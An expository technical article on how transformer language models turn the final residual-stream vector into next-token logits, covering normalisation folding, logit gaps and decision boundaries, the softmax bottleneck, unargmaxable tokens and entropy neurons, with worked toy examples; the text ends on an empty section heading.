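# How a language model's next token depends on the residual stream and the unembedding directions

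## From the residual stream to the next token

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a neural network design from 2017. A transformer produces text one piece at a time. It computes the probabilities, a piece is chosen based on them and added to the text, and the computation runs again on the longer text. Most of that computation is intricate and only partly understood, but its last stage is simple and well understood. The network produces one list of a few thousand numbers, compares it with a fixed list for each candidate piece, and scores each candidate by how well the two lists match.

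Language models predict text in pieces called tokens. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) says a typical vocabulary includes common word segments such as "cious", "ing" and "pre", frequent whole words such as "is", and single characters, so any word can be spelled in tokens. Each model's vocabulary is fixed. Llama-3.1-8B scores 128,256 tokens at every step, and Qwen3-8B scores 151,936.

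The lists of numbers are vectors, which can be pictured as arrows with a length and a direction in a space of many dimensions. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It also equals the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. It is large and positive when long arrows point the same way, zero when they are at right angles (orthogonal), and negative when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. The cosine alone, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how closely the directions agree, regardless of length.

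### A running sum at every position

A transformer begins by looking up one learned vector for each token of the input, the token's input embedding. Some models add a second vector that encodes the token's place in the sequence. The result is the first value of the residual stream, a vector that the model keeps at each position and that every layer adds to. A layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other positions, and the feed-forward part works on each position separately. In GPT-2 and most of its successors, each part takes a normalised copy of the stream as its input, computes a new vector and adds it to the stream itself. If x₀ is the starting vector, and a_ℓ and f_ℓ are the outputs of the two parts of layer ℓ, then after L layers the stream holds

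r = x₀ + (a₁ + f₁) + (a₂ + f₂) + … + (a_L + f_L)

No layer overwrites anything. A later layer can only cancel an earlier contribution by adding its opposite.

This description of the architecture comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a study by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic. Additive connections between layers were not new, and the study traces them to highway networks and the earlier LSTM, but it shifted the emphasis to the running sum and treated layers as taking information from it and adding information back. Elhage and colleagues developed the idea on toy models with at most two layers, no feed-forward parts and no explicit treatment of normalisation. The running sum does not depend on those simplifications, because it follows from how transformers are wired. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective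 on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the same layer-by-layer update for models of up to 32 billion parameters.

Individual coordinates of the residual stream have no fixed meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, and adjusting every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Rotation preserves lengths, angles and dot products, so a geometric account of the model can use only those.

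A prompt of 500 tokens leaves 500 residual vectors after the last layer, and each of them could yield a prediction. A mask inside the attention parts makes the vector at position t depend only on tokens 1 to t, so it can be used to predict token t + 1. Training uses all these predictions at once, because the true next token is available at every position. During generation, the text already contains tokens 2 to 500, so the model only needs to predict token 501. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) describes the output stage as using the last state and ignoring the others. The earlier positions still affect the prediction, but only through attention, before the readout starts. From here on, r means the vector at the last position after the last layer.

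### The readout, step by step

The first step is normalisation, which brings r to a standard scale. Two versions are common. LayerNorm, which the Pythia models use, subtracts the average of the coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, which the Llama and Qwen models use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. One formula covers both:

u = (r − r̄) / s(r)

For LayerNorm, r̄ is the mean of r's coordinates, which is subtracted from each one, and s(r) is their standard deviation. For RMSNorm, r̄ is zero and s(r) is the square root of the mean squared coordinate. Implementations also add a tiny constant under the root to avoid dividing by zero. The vector u is the final state.

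Normalisation has a second half. It multiplies each coordinate of u by its own learned weight, and LayerNorm also adds a learned offset. Write γ for the list of weights, β for the offsets and ⊙ for multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The unembedding matrix then takes over. It has one row per token, m_t for token t, and the dot product of that row with the normalised vector gives the token's score, or logit. A prediction head is "sometimes accompanied by a bias", in the words of *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), so a constant c_t may join in:

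z_t = m_t · (γ ⊙ u + β) + c_t

This is correct but clumsy, because the learned weights sit between the two vectors that matter. They can move. A dot product is a sum of products, one for each coordinate, and in each product it makes no difference whether γ_j multiplies the entry of u or the entry of m_t. So let the row absorb the weights, w_t = γ ⊙ m_t, and collect everything that does not depend on u into one constant, b_t = m_t · β + c_t. What remains is

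z_t = w_t · u + b_t

The vector w_t is the unembedding vector of token t. It is the same for every prompt. RMSNorm has no offset β, so b_t is zero in a model that uses RMSNorm, unless the prediction head has its own bias.

Folding leaves every logit exactly unchanged and is standard practice. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, folds the weights this way before analysing the matrix. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, also fold in LayerNorm's subtraction of the average, which is another fixed linear operation. Only the division by s(r) cannot be folded in, because s(r) depends on r and therefore on the prompt. Elhage and colleagues made the same distinction in 2021.

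Xu's example of an open choice is the sentence "She poured the milk into the", where both "cup" and "glass" may be likely. Suppose a toy model with two coordinates and RMSNorm reaches r = (1, 7) at this point. The average squared coordinate is 25, so s(r) = 5 and u = (0.2, 1.4). Let the learned weights be γ = (2, 0.5), and let the stored rows be (4, 1) for "cup", (1, 2) for "glass" and (−1, 1) for "bucket". Folding γ into these rows gives (8, 0.5), (2, 1) and (−2, 0.5). The logits are then 2.3, 1.8 and 0.3, so "cup" has the highest.

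Multiplying u by the stored rows without applying the weights would give 2.2 for "cup" and 3.0 for "glass", so the wrong token would score highest. The same mistake can happen with real models. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026), which translates internal vectors of a Gemma-2 model into tokens, reports that the model's final normalisation weights range from roughly −1.10 to 81.50. Gemma-2 multiplies by one plus the stored weight, so the true factors run from about −0.1 to 82.5. Leaving them out would make the weight of some coordinates wrong by a factor of eighty. Researchers also need to account for these factors when they use the readout on earlier layers.

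### From logits to a token

Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. It usually comes with a temperature T, a positive number that whoever runs the model can set:

p_t = exp(z_t / T) / Σ_i exp(z_i / T)

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's own distribution. A lower temperature stretches the gaps between logits and concentrates probability on the leader, while a higher one shrinks the gaps and pushes the distribution towards uniform. For the three tokens of the toy model:

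| Token | Logit | Probability at T = 0.5 | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 2.3 | 72% | 57% | 47% |
| glass | 1.8 | 27% | 35% | 36% |
| bucket | 0.3 | 1% | 8% | 17% |

The order never changes, because exponentiation and division by a positive number both preserve it.

Greedy decoding chooses the token with the highest probability. This is always the token with the highest logit, so greedy decoding needs neither the softmax nor a temperature. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. As the temperature T falls towards zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, so Phuong and Hutter label zero temperature as the most likely continuation. That label is slightly too strong, because greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, and the resulting text need not be the most likely overall.

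The choice between sampling and greedy decoding matters for any experiment on what makes a model change its output. With sampling at T = 1, the toy model outputs "glass" in about a third of runs, even though nothing inside it has changed. With greedy decoding, the output changes only if a different token has the highest logit.

Adding the same number k to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, and much of the geometry depends on this property. Each exponential gains the factor exp(k / T), which cancels because it appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator. For example, logits of 102.3, 101.8 and 100.3 give exactly the probabilities in the table. The shift doesn't affect greedy decoding either, since the same token still has the highest logit. A logit on its own therefore carries no information about how likely its token is, and the choice of token depends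 on the differences between logits.

Adding one fixed vector v to every unembedding vector also leaves the probabilities unchanged, because every logit changes by the same amount, v · u. The position of the whole cloud of unembedding vectors is therefore arbitrary, and only their positions relative to one another matter. Xu uses this to centre the cloud, subtracting the vocabulary average from each vector to remove the component they share.

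### Two vectors for each token

Each token has two vectors in the same space. Its input embedding starts the residual stream when the token is in the text, and its unembedding vector scores the token as a candidate for what comes next. Despite the name, unembedding does not undo the embedding. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, which can only multiply the current token's embedding by the unembedding matrix. At best, this model matches how often each token follows the current one in ordinary text. After "Barack", it should give "Obama" a high score, whereas an unembedding that inverted the embedding would give "Barack" again.

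Some models nevertheless use a single matrix for both embedding and unembedding, a practice called weight tying. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) traces it to two 2017 papers on recurrent networks, which reported better predictions with fewer parameters. Tying saves the largest share of parameters in small models. The two matrices hold over 73% of all parameters in the 70-million-parameter Pythia, which does not tie them, but only about 9% at 2.8 billion parameters. Smaller models therefore tend to tie their weights, and larger ones tend not to. GPT-2 and the Qwen3 models up to 4 billion parameters use tying, and *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) reports that Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 do too. Qwen3 models from 8 billion parameters upward, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3 keep separate matrices.

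When the embedding and unembedding matrices are separate, training gives each token two vectors that point in different directions. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, compared each token's embedding with its own unembedding vector in several untied models and found the pairs largely orthogonal. Lopardo and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.012 in an untied OLMo model of 1 billion parameters and −0.001 in Pythia-2.8B. Two unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would also give values this close to zero, so these results show only that the vectors are not aligned. However, when Lopardo and colleagues fitted the best rotation from one matrix to the other, the average cosine rose to 0.440 and 0.456, and an unrestricted linear map raised it to 0.574 and 0.518. Any fitted map will find some agreement, but figures of this size suggest that the two matrices arrange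 the vocabulary in partly similar patterns that lie along different directions.

A tied matrix serves as both the input and output matrix, but it appears to resemble an untied model's output matrix more than its input matrix. After a linear fit, the matrix of a tied OLMo-1B has an average cosine of 0.719 with the output matrix of its untied counterpart and 0.525 with the input matrix. The two OLMo models were trained on different versions of their dataset, so tying is not the only difference between them, but comparing a tied GPT-Neo model with Pythia gives the same ordering, 0.637 to 0.507. Lopardo and colleagues attribute this bias toward the output matrix to early training, when the gradients from the output side are much larger than those from the input side. Scaling up the input-side gradients during training reduced the bias, which supports that explanation.

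Even in a tied model, the vector that scores a token differs from the one that embeds it. Both come from the same stored row m_t, but the score uses w_t, which is m_t with each coordinate multiplied by the corresponding weight in γ. Unless the weights in γ are all equal, m_t and w_t point in different directions.

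## The contest between two tokens

The difference between two logits is itself a dot product with u. For tokens a and b, with biases b_a and b_b, subtracting one readout formula from the other gives

z_a − z_b = (w_a − w_b) · u + (b_a − b_b)

The vector w_a − w_b is the contrast direction of the pair. It is the same for every prompt because the unembedding vectors are fixed. Token a has the higher logit when the dot product of u and the contrast direction is positive, and token b does when it is negative. Only the component of u along the contrast direction affects the gap between the two logits. In a model whose residual stream has 2,560 coordinates, u can therefore move in 2,559 independent directions without changing that gap, although such a move may give a third token the highest logit.

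The gap also determines the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. Dividing one softmax formula by the other cancels the denominator and leaves p_a / p_b = exp((z_a − z_b) / T). At T = 1, a gap of 0.2 makes a about 1.2 times as likely as b, and a gap of 2 makes it about 7.4 times as likely. When a is the most likely token and b the second most likely, the gap is the margin.

### The distance to a tie

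The two tokens tie wherever (w_a − w_b) · u + (b_a − b_b) = 0. These states form a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it: a line in a plane, or a plane in ordinary space. It lies at right angles to the contrast direction, so the shortest route from u to a tie runs along that direction. A step of length s along this route changes the gap by s times the length of w_a − w_b. The distance to the tie is therefore

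distance = |z_a − z_b| / ‖w_a − w_b‖

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. The same margin can thus mean a short distance or a long one. It means a short distance when the two unembedding vectors are far apart, because the logits then change quickly as u moves.

This example reuses "She poured the milk into the", with simpler numbers and no biases. For now u can be any point in the plane, although normalisation restricts it in a real model. Here u is (1, 0.8), and the vectors are (2, 1) for "cup" and (1, 2) for "glass". The logits are 2.8 and 2.6, so "cup" has a margin of 0.2. The contrast direction is (1, −1), which has length 1.41, so the distance from u to the nearest tie is 0.2 / 1.41, or about 0.14. That tie is at (0.9, 0.9), where both logits are 2.7. "Cup" has the higher logit when the first coordinate of u is larger than the second, and "glass" does when it is smaller.

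### Why one token's vector does not settle the choice

The choice between "cup" and "glass" depends on the difference between their logits, so the output can change to "glass" even when u moves further along the vector for "cup". The vector for "cup" is (1.5, 1.5) + (0.5, −0.5) and the vector for "glass" is (1.5, 1.5) − (0.5, −0.5), so most of each vector is shared. When u is (1, 0.8), the shared part adds 2.7 to both logits, and the remaining part adds 0.1 to the logit for "cup" and subtracts 0.1 from the logit for "glass". If u moves to (1.5, 1.6), its projection onto the vector for "cup" rises from 1.25 to 2.06 and the logit for "cup" rises from 2.8 to 4.6. But the logit for "glass" rises from 2.6 to 4.7, so the output changes to "glass".

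The projection also depends on an arbitrary choice of origin. Adding (3, 3) to every token vector turns "cup" into (5, 4) and "glass" into (4, 5). At the original u = (1, 0.8), each logit rises by 5.4, to 8.2 and 8.0. The contrast direction is still (1, −1), and the margin, the tie, the distance and the probabilities all stay the same. The cosines with u rise from 0.98 to exactly 1 for "cup" and from 0.91 to 0.98 for "glass", so a token's cosine with u can increase without the token becoming more likely.

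Now return to the original vectors and add a third token, "bowl", at (4, −1):

| Token | Vector | Length | Logit at u = (1, 0.8) | Cosine with u | Distance from u |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | (2, 1) | 2.24 | 2.8 | 0.98 | 1.02 |
| glass | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 2.6 | 0.91 | 1.20 |
| bowl | (4, −1) | 4.12 | 3.2 | 0.61 | 3.50 |

"Bowl" has the highest logit even though its vector has the lowest cosine similarity with u. Its vector is nearly twice as long as the others, which more than compensates for the lower cosine.

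### Regions of the whole vocabulary

With a full vocabulary, token a is the greedy choice when its logit exceeds that of every other token b, which means that (w_a − w_b) · u + (b_a − b_b) is positive for every b. Each of these conditions confines u to one side of a hyperplane, and the states that meet all of them form the decision region of a. The region is convex because each logit gap changes linearly along the straight line between two states, so a gap that is positive at both states is also positive everywhere between them.

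In a model without biases, multiplying u by a positive number multiplies every gap by that number, so the same token wins and every region extends outwards without end. Biases can make some regions bounded. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) point out in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* that the scale of the state then matters as well as its direction.

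The nearest boundary may be with a token other than the runner-up. Suppose the vocabulary consists of "cup", "glass" and "saucer", with "saucer" at (−2, 5.5). At u = (1, 0.8) the logit for "saucer" is 2.4, which puts it third, 0.4 behind "cup". But because its vector is far from that of "cup", the tie between them is only 0.07 away, half the distance to the tie between "cup" and "glass". Finding the shortest move that changes the output therefore requires dividing each rival's logit gap by the length of its contrast direction and taking the smallest result.

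Several papers call these regions Voronoi cells. A Voronoi diagram divides space among a set of points by assigning every location to the nearest one. Whether decision regions fit this description depends on the formula for squared distance:

‖u − w_a‖² = ‖u‖² − 2 w_a · u + ‖w_a‖²

The first term is the same for every token, so the nearest vector is the one with the largest value of w_a · u − ‖w_a‖²/2, whereas the greedy choice has the largest value of w_a · u + b_a. In a model without biases, the two rules agree everywhere only if all token vectors have the same length. "Cup" and "glass" have vectors of the same length, and "cup", the nearer of the two, also has the higher logit. "Bowl" has the highest logit even though it is by far the most distant. Regions like these form a power diagram, which is a Voronoi diagram with a separate constant added to the squared distance from each point.

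*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) derives the nearest-vector rule for a model with tied weights and no biases. The derivation correctly requires the vectors to have equal lengths, but the formal definition that follows wrongly drops this requirement. Weight tying makes the embedding and unembedding matrices identical, but their rows can still differ in length, as in the "bowl" example, which has no biases and could come from a tied model. The error doesn't affect Mabrok's margin measurements, because they use the logits themselves. *Decision Potential Surface* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the correct equation for a tie, including biases, but makes the same error when it calls the resulting regions Voronoi cells without any condition on lengths.

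The description may be a reasonable approximation for some models. Brett (2026), in *Geometric Properties of the Voronoi Tessellation in Latent Semantic Manifolds*, reports that token vector lengths in Qwen3.5-4B-Base have a standard deviation below 5% of their mean. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) finds a roughly normal distribution of lengths in Pythia and conjectures that token vectors generally lie near the surface of a sphere. If two vectors had lengths of 1 and 1.05, the two rules' comparisons would differ by about 0.05, so the rules would disagree only in a close contest. However, Brett's figure is for the stored rows. Folding the normalisation weights into them changes their lengths but not the logits, so how closely the regions match Voronoi cells depends on the choice of coordinates.

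### How many states lie near a boundary

Mabrok also proposes a law for how often contests are close. It assumes that the final states for all possible texts lie on a smooth, bounded surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, which mathematicians call a manifold. Let η(ε) be the share of that surface on which the margin is below ε. For small ε the law is

η(ε) ≈ α ε

so halving the threshold halves the share. The states with a margin below ε form a thin strip along the boundaries between regions. Close to a boundary the margin grows in proportion to the distance from it, so the width of the strip is proportional to ε. The constant α is larger when there is more boundary and smaller when the margin rises steeply on either side. Mabrok's formula for α is doubtful, because the proof introduces a minimum steepness and then uses it as the actual steepness everywhere. The linear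 growth doesn't depend on that step.

To test the law, Mabrok ran six models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, on Wikipedia passages and collected about 1,800 states per layer. If η grows in proportion to ε, a plot of log η against log ε is a line with slope 1. The measured slopes ranged from 0.873 to 1.117. Brett repeated the test with 256,577 positions in Qwen3.5-4B-Base and found that the points lay almost perfectly on a straight line with slope 0.912.

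| Margin between the top two logits | Mabrok's six models | Qwen3.5-4B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.041–0.055 | 0.065 |
| Median | 0.487–0.641 | 1.030 |
| 95th percentile | 1.484–1.756 | 6.153 |
| Share of positions below 0.5 | 40–51% | 30% |

Close contests are common in all seven models. A margin of 0.5 makes the top token only 1.65 times as likely as the runner-up at T = 1, and in the smaller models nearly half of all positions have a smaller margin than that. A small change in the logits could change the top token at these positions, though the counts don't measure how often this happens. Among Mabrok's models, the larger ones have somewhat higher median margins (0.55 to 0.64) than the smaller ones (0.49 to 0.54), and Brett interprets Qwen's higher median as a continuation of this trend. That may be right, but Qwen3.5-4B also differs from the others in architecture, vocabulary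 and training data.

Brett estimates α at 0.762 for Qwen. With this value, the law predicts that 5.0% of positions have a margin below 0.065, which matches Brett's measurement. At a threshold of ε = 0.5, it predicts 38%, well above the measured 30%, so the true curve bends downwards as ε grows. This bend explains the slope of 0.912. Brett attributes the low slope to a positive correction term, but a positive term would raise the slope above 1.

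These results are weaker evidence for a manifold than Mabrok suggests. Any collection of margins gives a slope near 1 if values just above zero are about as common as slightly larger ones, whatever shape the states form. The theorem is also about the volume of a surface, while both experiments count states that ordinary text produces. The results are still useful because they show that margins thin out smoothly towards zero, with no empty zone around the boundaries and no pile-up on them.

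When the margin between two tokens is very small, rounding can make their logits exactly equal even though the state lies clearly on one side of the hyperplane between them. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with about two to three significant decimal digits. For logits between 1 and 8, neighbouring values in this format are roughly 0.008 to 0.06 apart. Brett found that Qwen's quarter of a million margins took only 223 distinct values in bfloat16. Recomputing only the final multiplication in 32-bit arithmetic, from the same stored states, gave 238,399.

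### From one token to a whole sequence

Liang and colleagues extend the idea of a boundary to complete outputs. They define it over prompts: a prompt lies on the boundary if its two most likely output sequences have equal probability. Their decision potential surface assigns every prompt a height,

Φ = (log P(first sequence) − log P(second sequence))²

and the boundary is the set of prompts with height zero. If the output is a single token and T = 1, the difference in log probability equals the difference in logits, so Φ is the squared margin. "Cup" against "glass" has a height of 0.04.

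For longer outputs, nobody can compute this surface exactly. Liang and colleagues calculate that Qwen3-8B, with outputs of up to 32,768 tokens, has about 10^169,790 possible sequences. They approximate the surface by drawing K sequences from the model and using the two most likely, and they prove error bounds that shrink as K grows.

The simple geometry of the single-token case does not apply to longer sequences, because once two sequences diverge, the model computes their later tokens from different texts and therefore different final states. No single contrast direction separates the sequences. The surface describes the most likely sequence overall, which greedy decoding may miss. A prompt can be far from zero height and still have a nearly tied first token.

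### Tokens that can never win

Adding "bowl" at (4, −1) did more to "cup" than beat it at one state. The vector for "cup" lies on the straight line between the other two, and equals two thirds of the vector for "glass" plus one third of the vector for "bowl". Without biases the logits obey the same relation at every u:

z_cup = (2/3) z_glass + (1/3) z_bowl

An average can't exceed the larger of the numbers in it, so "cup" can never score higher than both of the other tokens. At best it ties with them, on the line where both coordinates of u are equal, so greedy decoding could output it only in a tie.

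The same argument works in any number of dimensions. The convex hull of a set of points consists of all their weighted averages, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. For pins in a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. If a token's vector lies strictly inside the hull of the others, and the model has no biases, then at every u except zero some other token has a higher logit. Demeter, Kimmel and Downey showed this in *Stolen Probability* (2020) and found evidence of such tokens in small language models built on LSTMs, an older kind of network, though the effect began to fade as the number of dimensions rose to 200. Grivas and colleagues call these tokens unargmaxable, because the argmax (the token with the highest logit) can never be one of them. Sampling can still pick them, but their probability is always below 50% because another token is more likely.

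A bias can let a token win even if its vector lies inside the hull. If "cup" has a bias of 0.1 and the others have none, it wins in the narrow strip where the first coordinate of u minus the second is between -0.1 and 0.05. To handle such cases, Grivas and colleagues search for a state where each token wins. The search starts at the token's own vector. If another token wins there, the search reflects the state across the hyperplane where the two tie, and it repeats this until the chosen token wins or 2,500 steps have passed. If the search fails, they use linear programming, an exact method for solving systems of linear inequalities, to find a winning state or prove that none exists.

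Grivas and colleagues tested 150 models this way. None of the seven language models, which included GPT-2 and BERT, had an unargmaxable token, and the search took fewer than 1.2 steps per token on average. Of the 143 translation models, 13 had some, all from one collection of 32 models, which used 512 dimensions and a bias. The affected tokens were mostly single characters and encoding artefacts. Only two were recognisable word stems, "erecti" and most of the Russian word for "preliminary", and both entered the vocabulary through quirks of tokenisation.

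These tests predate current large models, but the geometry suggests that the problem should be at least as rare in them. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a token's vector has many more directions in which it can extend beyond the others. In random matrices with 10,000 tokens, Grivas and colleagues expected no unargmaxable tokens beyond about 30 dimensions. If all token vectors were distinct and equally long, and there were no biases, no token would be unargmaxable, because setting u equal to w_a would give token a the highest logit. The small spread of lengths in Qwen therefore also makes unargmaxable tokens less likely. Even when some state would give a token the highest logit, the layers below may never produce that state.

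### The softmax bottleneck

The relation between "cup", "glass" and "bowl" is one example of a wider restriction. The model has far more tokens than dimensions, so it cannot set all its logits independently. Qwen3.5-4B, for instance, computes 248,320 logits from 2,560 numbers. Suppose the logits for many prompts are put in a table with one row per prompt. The table's rank, which is the number of linearly independent rows, is at most the number of dimensions, d. For log probabilities the limit is d + 1, because the softmax also subtracts a single number from every logit in a row. Yang and colleagues named this restriction the softmax bottleneck in 2018. If the true log probabilities of language have a higher rank, no choice of weights can reproduce them exactly.

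The restriction can exclude ordinary distributions. Suppose the milk sentence should end in "glass" or "bowl" half the time each, and never in "cup". Equal logits for "glass" and "bowl" force the same logit on "cup", so each of the three has a probability of one third. Chang and McCallum (2022) identify this as a general problem in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*. They explain that one final state cannot be close to several plausible words at once when the vectors of other words lie between them. The bottleneck also limits how tokens can be ranked. Four tokens have 24 possible orders, but only 12 can occur in two dimensions without biases.

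Greedy decoding only needs the right token to have the highest logit, which is a much weaker requirement than matching a full distribution. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that two dimensions are enough to meet it for a vocabulary of any size, while also bringing the token's probability as close as desired to the correct one. The construction places the token vectors at different points on a circle of radius 1 and sets u = k w_a, where a is the desired token. At k = 0 all tokens are equally likely. As k grows, the probability of a rises continuously towards 1, so each probability in between is reached at some value of k.

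With four tokens at the points of the compass, k = 1.63 gives the chosen token a probability of 70%. The two neighbouring tokens then get 13.7% each and the opposite one 2.7%, whatever the correct values are. The construction therefore makes the right token the most probable but cannot control which token comes second. It is also far from practical, because with 100,000 evenly spaced tokens, k would have to be about 500 million to give the chosen token a margin of 1 over its nearest neighbours. Normalisation, which fixes the length of u, is a smaller obstacle, because a third coordinate that no token vector uses can absorb the leftover length, provided the token vectors are long enough.

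A stronger result also covers the runner-up. *Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) shows that even a random unembedding matrix allows accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of top tokens, and supports the theory with experiments on random and trained matrices. The number of dimensions still limits how many top tokens a model can represent accurately. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) proves that representing every possible set of k equally likely tokens takes at least 2k dimensions, and that 2k are enough if the token vectors can be chosen freely. For k = 1 this agrees with Godey and Artzi's two dimensions. With 2,560 dimensions the limit is 1,280 tokens, far more than are plausible after most prompts, although trained vectors may not reach it.

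There is also some evidence that real text fits within the limit. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) compares a model's predictions with how often each token follows a given context in the training data. On the evaluation sample, a table of logits with the same rank limit as the model could match these frequencies well, and better than the model did. The bottleneck therefore explains little of the model's error on that sample, though a larger sample might need a higher rank.

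The restriction may do more harm during training. Training computes a correction for every logit, called a gradient, and sends it back through the unembedding matrix to the rest of the network. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) treats this as a second bottleneck, because the matrix compresses a correction with one number per token into one with d numbers. Godey and Artzi found that 95–99% of the gradient's length disappears at this step in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models. They trained eight models of about 2 billion parameters that differed only in the rank of the output layer. The rank-4,096 model reached the rank-32 model's final loss about 16 times faster than the rank-32 model did.

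A lower rank restricts both what a model can express and how it learns, and the comparison does not separate these effects. Godey and Artzi separate them in a second experiment, using an artificial language in which every text repeats a single token. They prove that a two-dimensional readout can solve this task. They trained a model with 576 dimensions on the language, using vocabularies of 1,024 to 131,072 tokens. The model learned the repetition easily with small vocabularies, but with the largest it failed to learn it properly at any learning rate they tried, even though each token appeared about 300 times on average in the training data.

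## The length of the final vector and the directions the unembedding barely reads

The model scores tokens using u, which is r after normalisation has removed differences in overall length. Multiplying r by a positive number multiplies the scale s(r) by the same number, so dividing r by s(r) gives the same u, apart from a negligible effect of the tiny constant under the root. A longer r therefore does not make the model more confident. The length of u is always the square root of the number of coordinates. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 coordinates, that length is 64 for every prompt.

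It matters how much of r lies in directions that affect the logits. Take a model with three coordinates, RMSNorm and no biases, in which every token vector has a third entry of zero. The third coordinate is then unread, because it contributes nothing to any dot product. Let "cup" be (2, 1, 0) and "glass" be (1, 2, 0), so that the contrast direction is (1, −1, 0). At r = (1, 0.8, 0) the scale is 0.74, and the gap between the two logits is 0.2 / 0.74, or 0.27. Raising the third coordinate to 2 leaves the 0.2 unchanged but increases the scale to 1.37, so the gap falls to 0.15. "Cup" goes from being 1.31 times as likely as "glass" to 1.16 times as likely.

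All other logit gaps in the vocabulary shrink by the same factor. An unread component therefore has the same effect as a higher temperature, and in this example it is equivalent to raising T from 1 to 1.85. If q is the part of r that the unembedding reads and x is the length of the unread part, every gap is proportional to 1 / √(‖q‖² + x²). The gaps are half as large as they would be at x = 0 when x is about 1.7 times the length of q.

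When the margin is small for this reason, it still takes just as large a change in r to cross a tie. The tie between "cup" and "glass" is still the plane where the first two entries of r are equal, and r is 0.14 away from it whatever the third entry is. Only the distance in u shrinks, from 0.19 to 0.10.

Biases can let the unread component change which token has the higher logit, because normalisation does not rescale them. Suppose "glass" has a bias 0.2 higher than "cup". The first gap becomes 0.27 − 0.2 = 0.07 in favour of "cup", and the second becomes 0.15 − 0.2 = −0.05, which favours "glass". As the unread component grows further, the gaps approach the differences between the biases. This can happen in GPT-2 and Pythia, where the offsets of LayerNorm act as biases, but not in Llama or Qwen models without a bias in the prediction head.

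### Neurons that adjust confidence

Trained models use this effect. Each neuron in a layer's feed-forward part computes a number, its activation, multiplies a fixed output vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream. In 2023 Katz and Belinkov noticed that a few neurons in GPT-2 have very long output vectors but hardly change the logits. This was odd because training usually penalises large weights, so a long vector with no use should have shrunk. Gurnee and colleagues later found the same neurons independently and named them entropy neurons. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability, and is zero when one token has all of it.

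Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) worked out the mechanism in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average over 25,600 tokens of web text and measured the change in the loss, which is the negative log probability of the actual next token. They then repeated this with the normalisation scale held at its original value. Holding the scale fixed hardly changed the result for 100 random neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, but for six entropy neurons it removed a large part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. The output vectors of these six neurons lie almost entirely within about a dozen of the model's 768 directions, and the unembedding barely responds to those dozen.

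According to Xu's summary of these experiments, about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect comes through the scale in GPT-2 and LLaMA-2 7B, but only about 40% does in Pythia. As the toy example suggests, averaging out the entropy neurons of LLaMA-2 7B changed the entropy of its output but rarely its top token.

Neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small works as a hedge. It slightly increases the loss when the model is right and prevents a very large loss when the model is confidently wrong. After the fragment "Mes", for instance, GPT-2 confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy", and the neuron's high activation reduced the loss. The neuron is also active in repeated text, where the model can copy what came before and predicts with high confidence. Stolfo and colleagues fed the model 100 tokens twice over and kept the neuron's activation from rising above its first-pass average. The entropy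 of the second-pass predictions fell by up to 70%. The neuron is activated by induction heads, attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Disabling three of them brought the neuron's activation close to its first-pass level.

Later work supports the explanation. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) retrained GPT-2 Medium to work with a fixed scale. After that, averaging out its three strongest entropy neurons no longer changed the loss. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares base and post-trained versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and finds largely the same entropy neurons in both, with similar properties. This suggests that post-training leaves the mechanism in place.

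*Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports a result that is harder to explain by rescaling alone. When prompts contradicted what a model had learned in training, fixing the entropy neurons at their average values switched the answer between the prompt's version and the stored one more often than doing the same to any of 100 random sets of neurons. Rescaling alone cannot change a greedy choice in a model without biases, so if the answers came from greedy decoding, some of the effect must have come from the small part of the neurons' output that does reach the logits.

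### Ranking directions by how strongly the unembedding reads them

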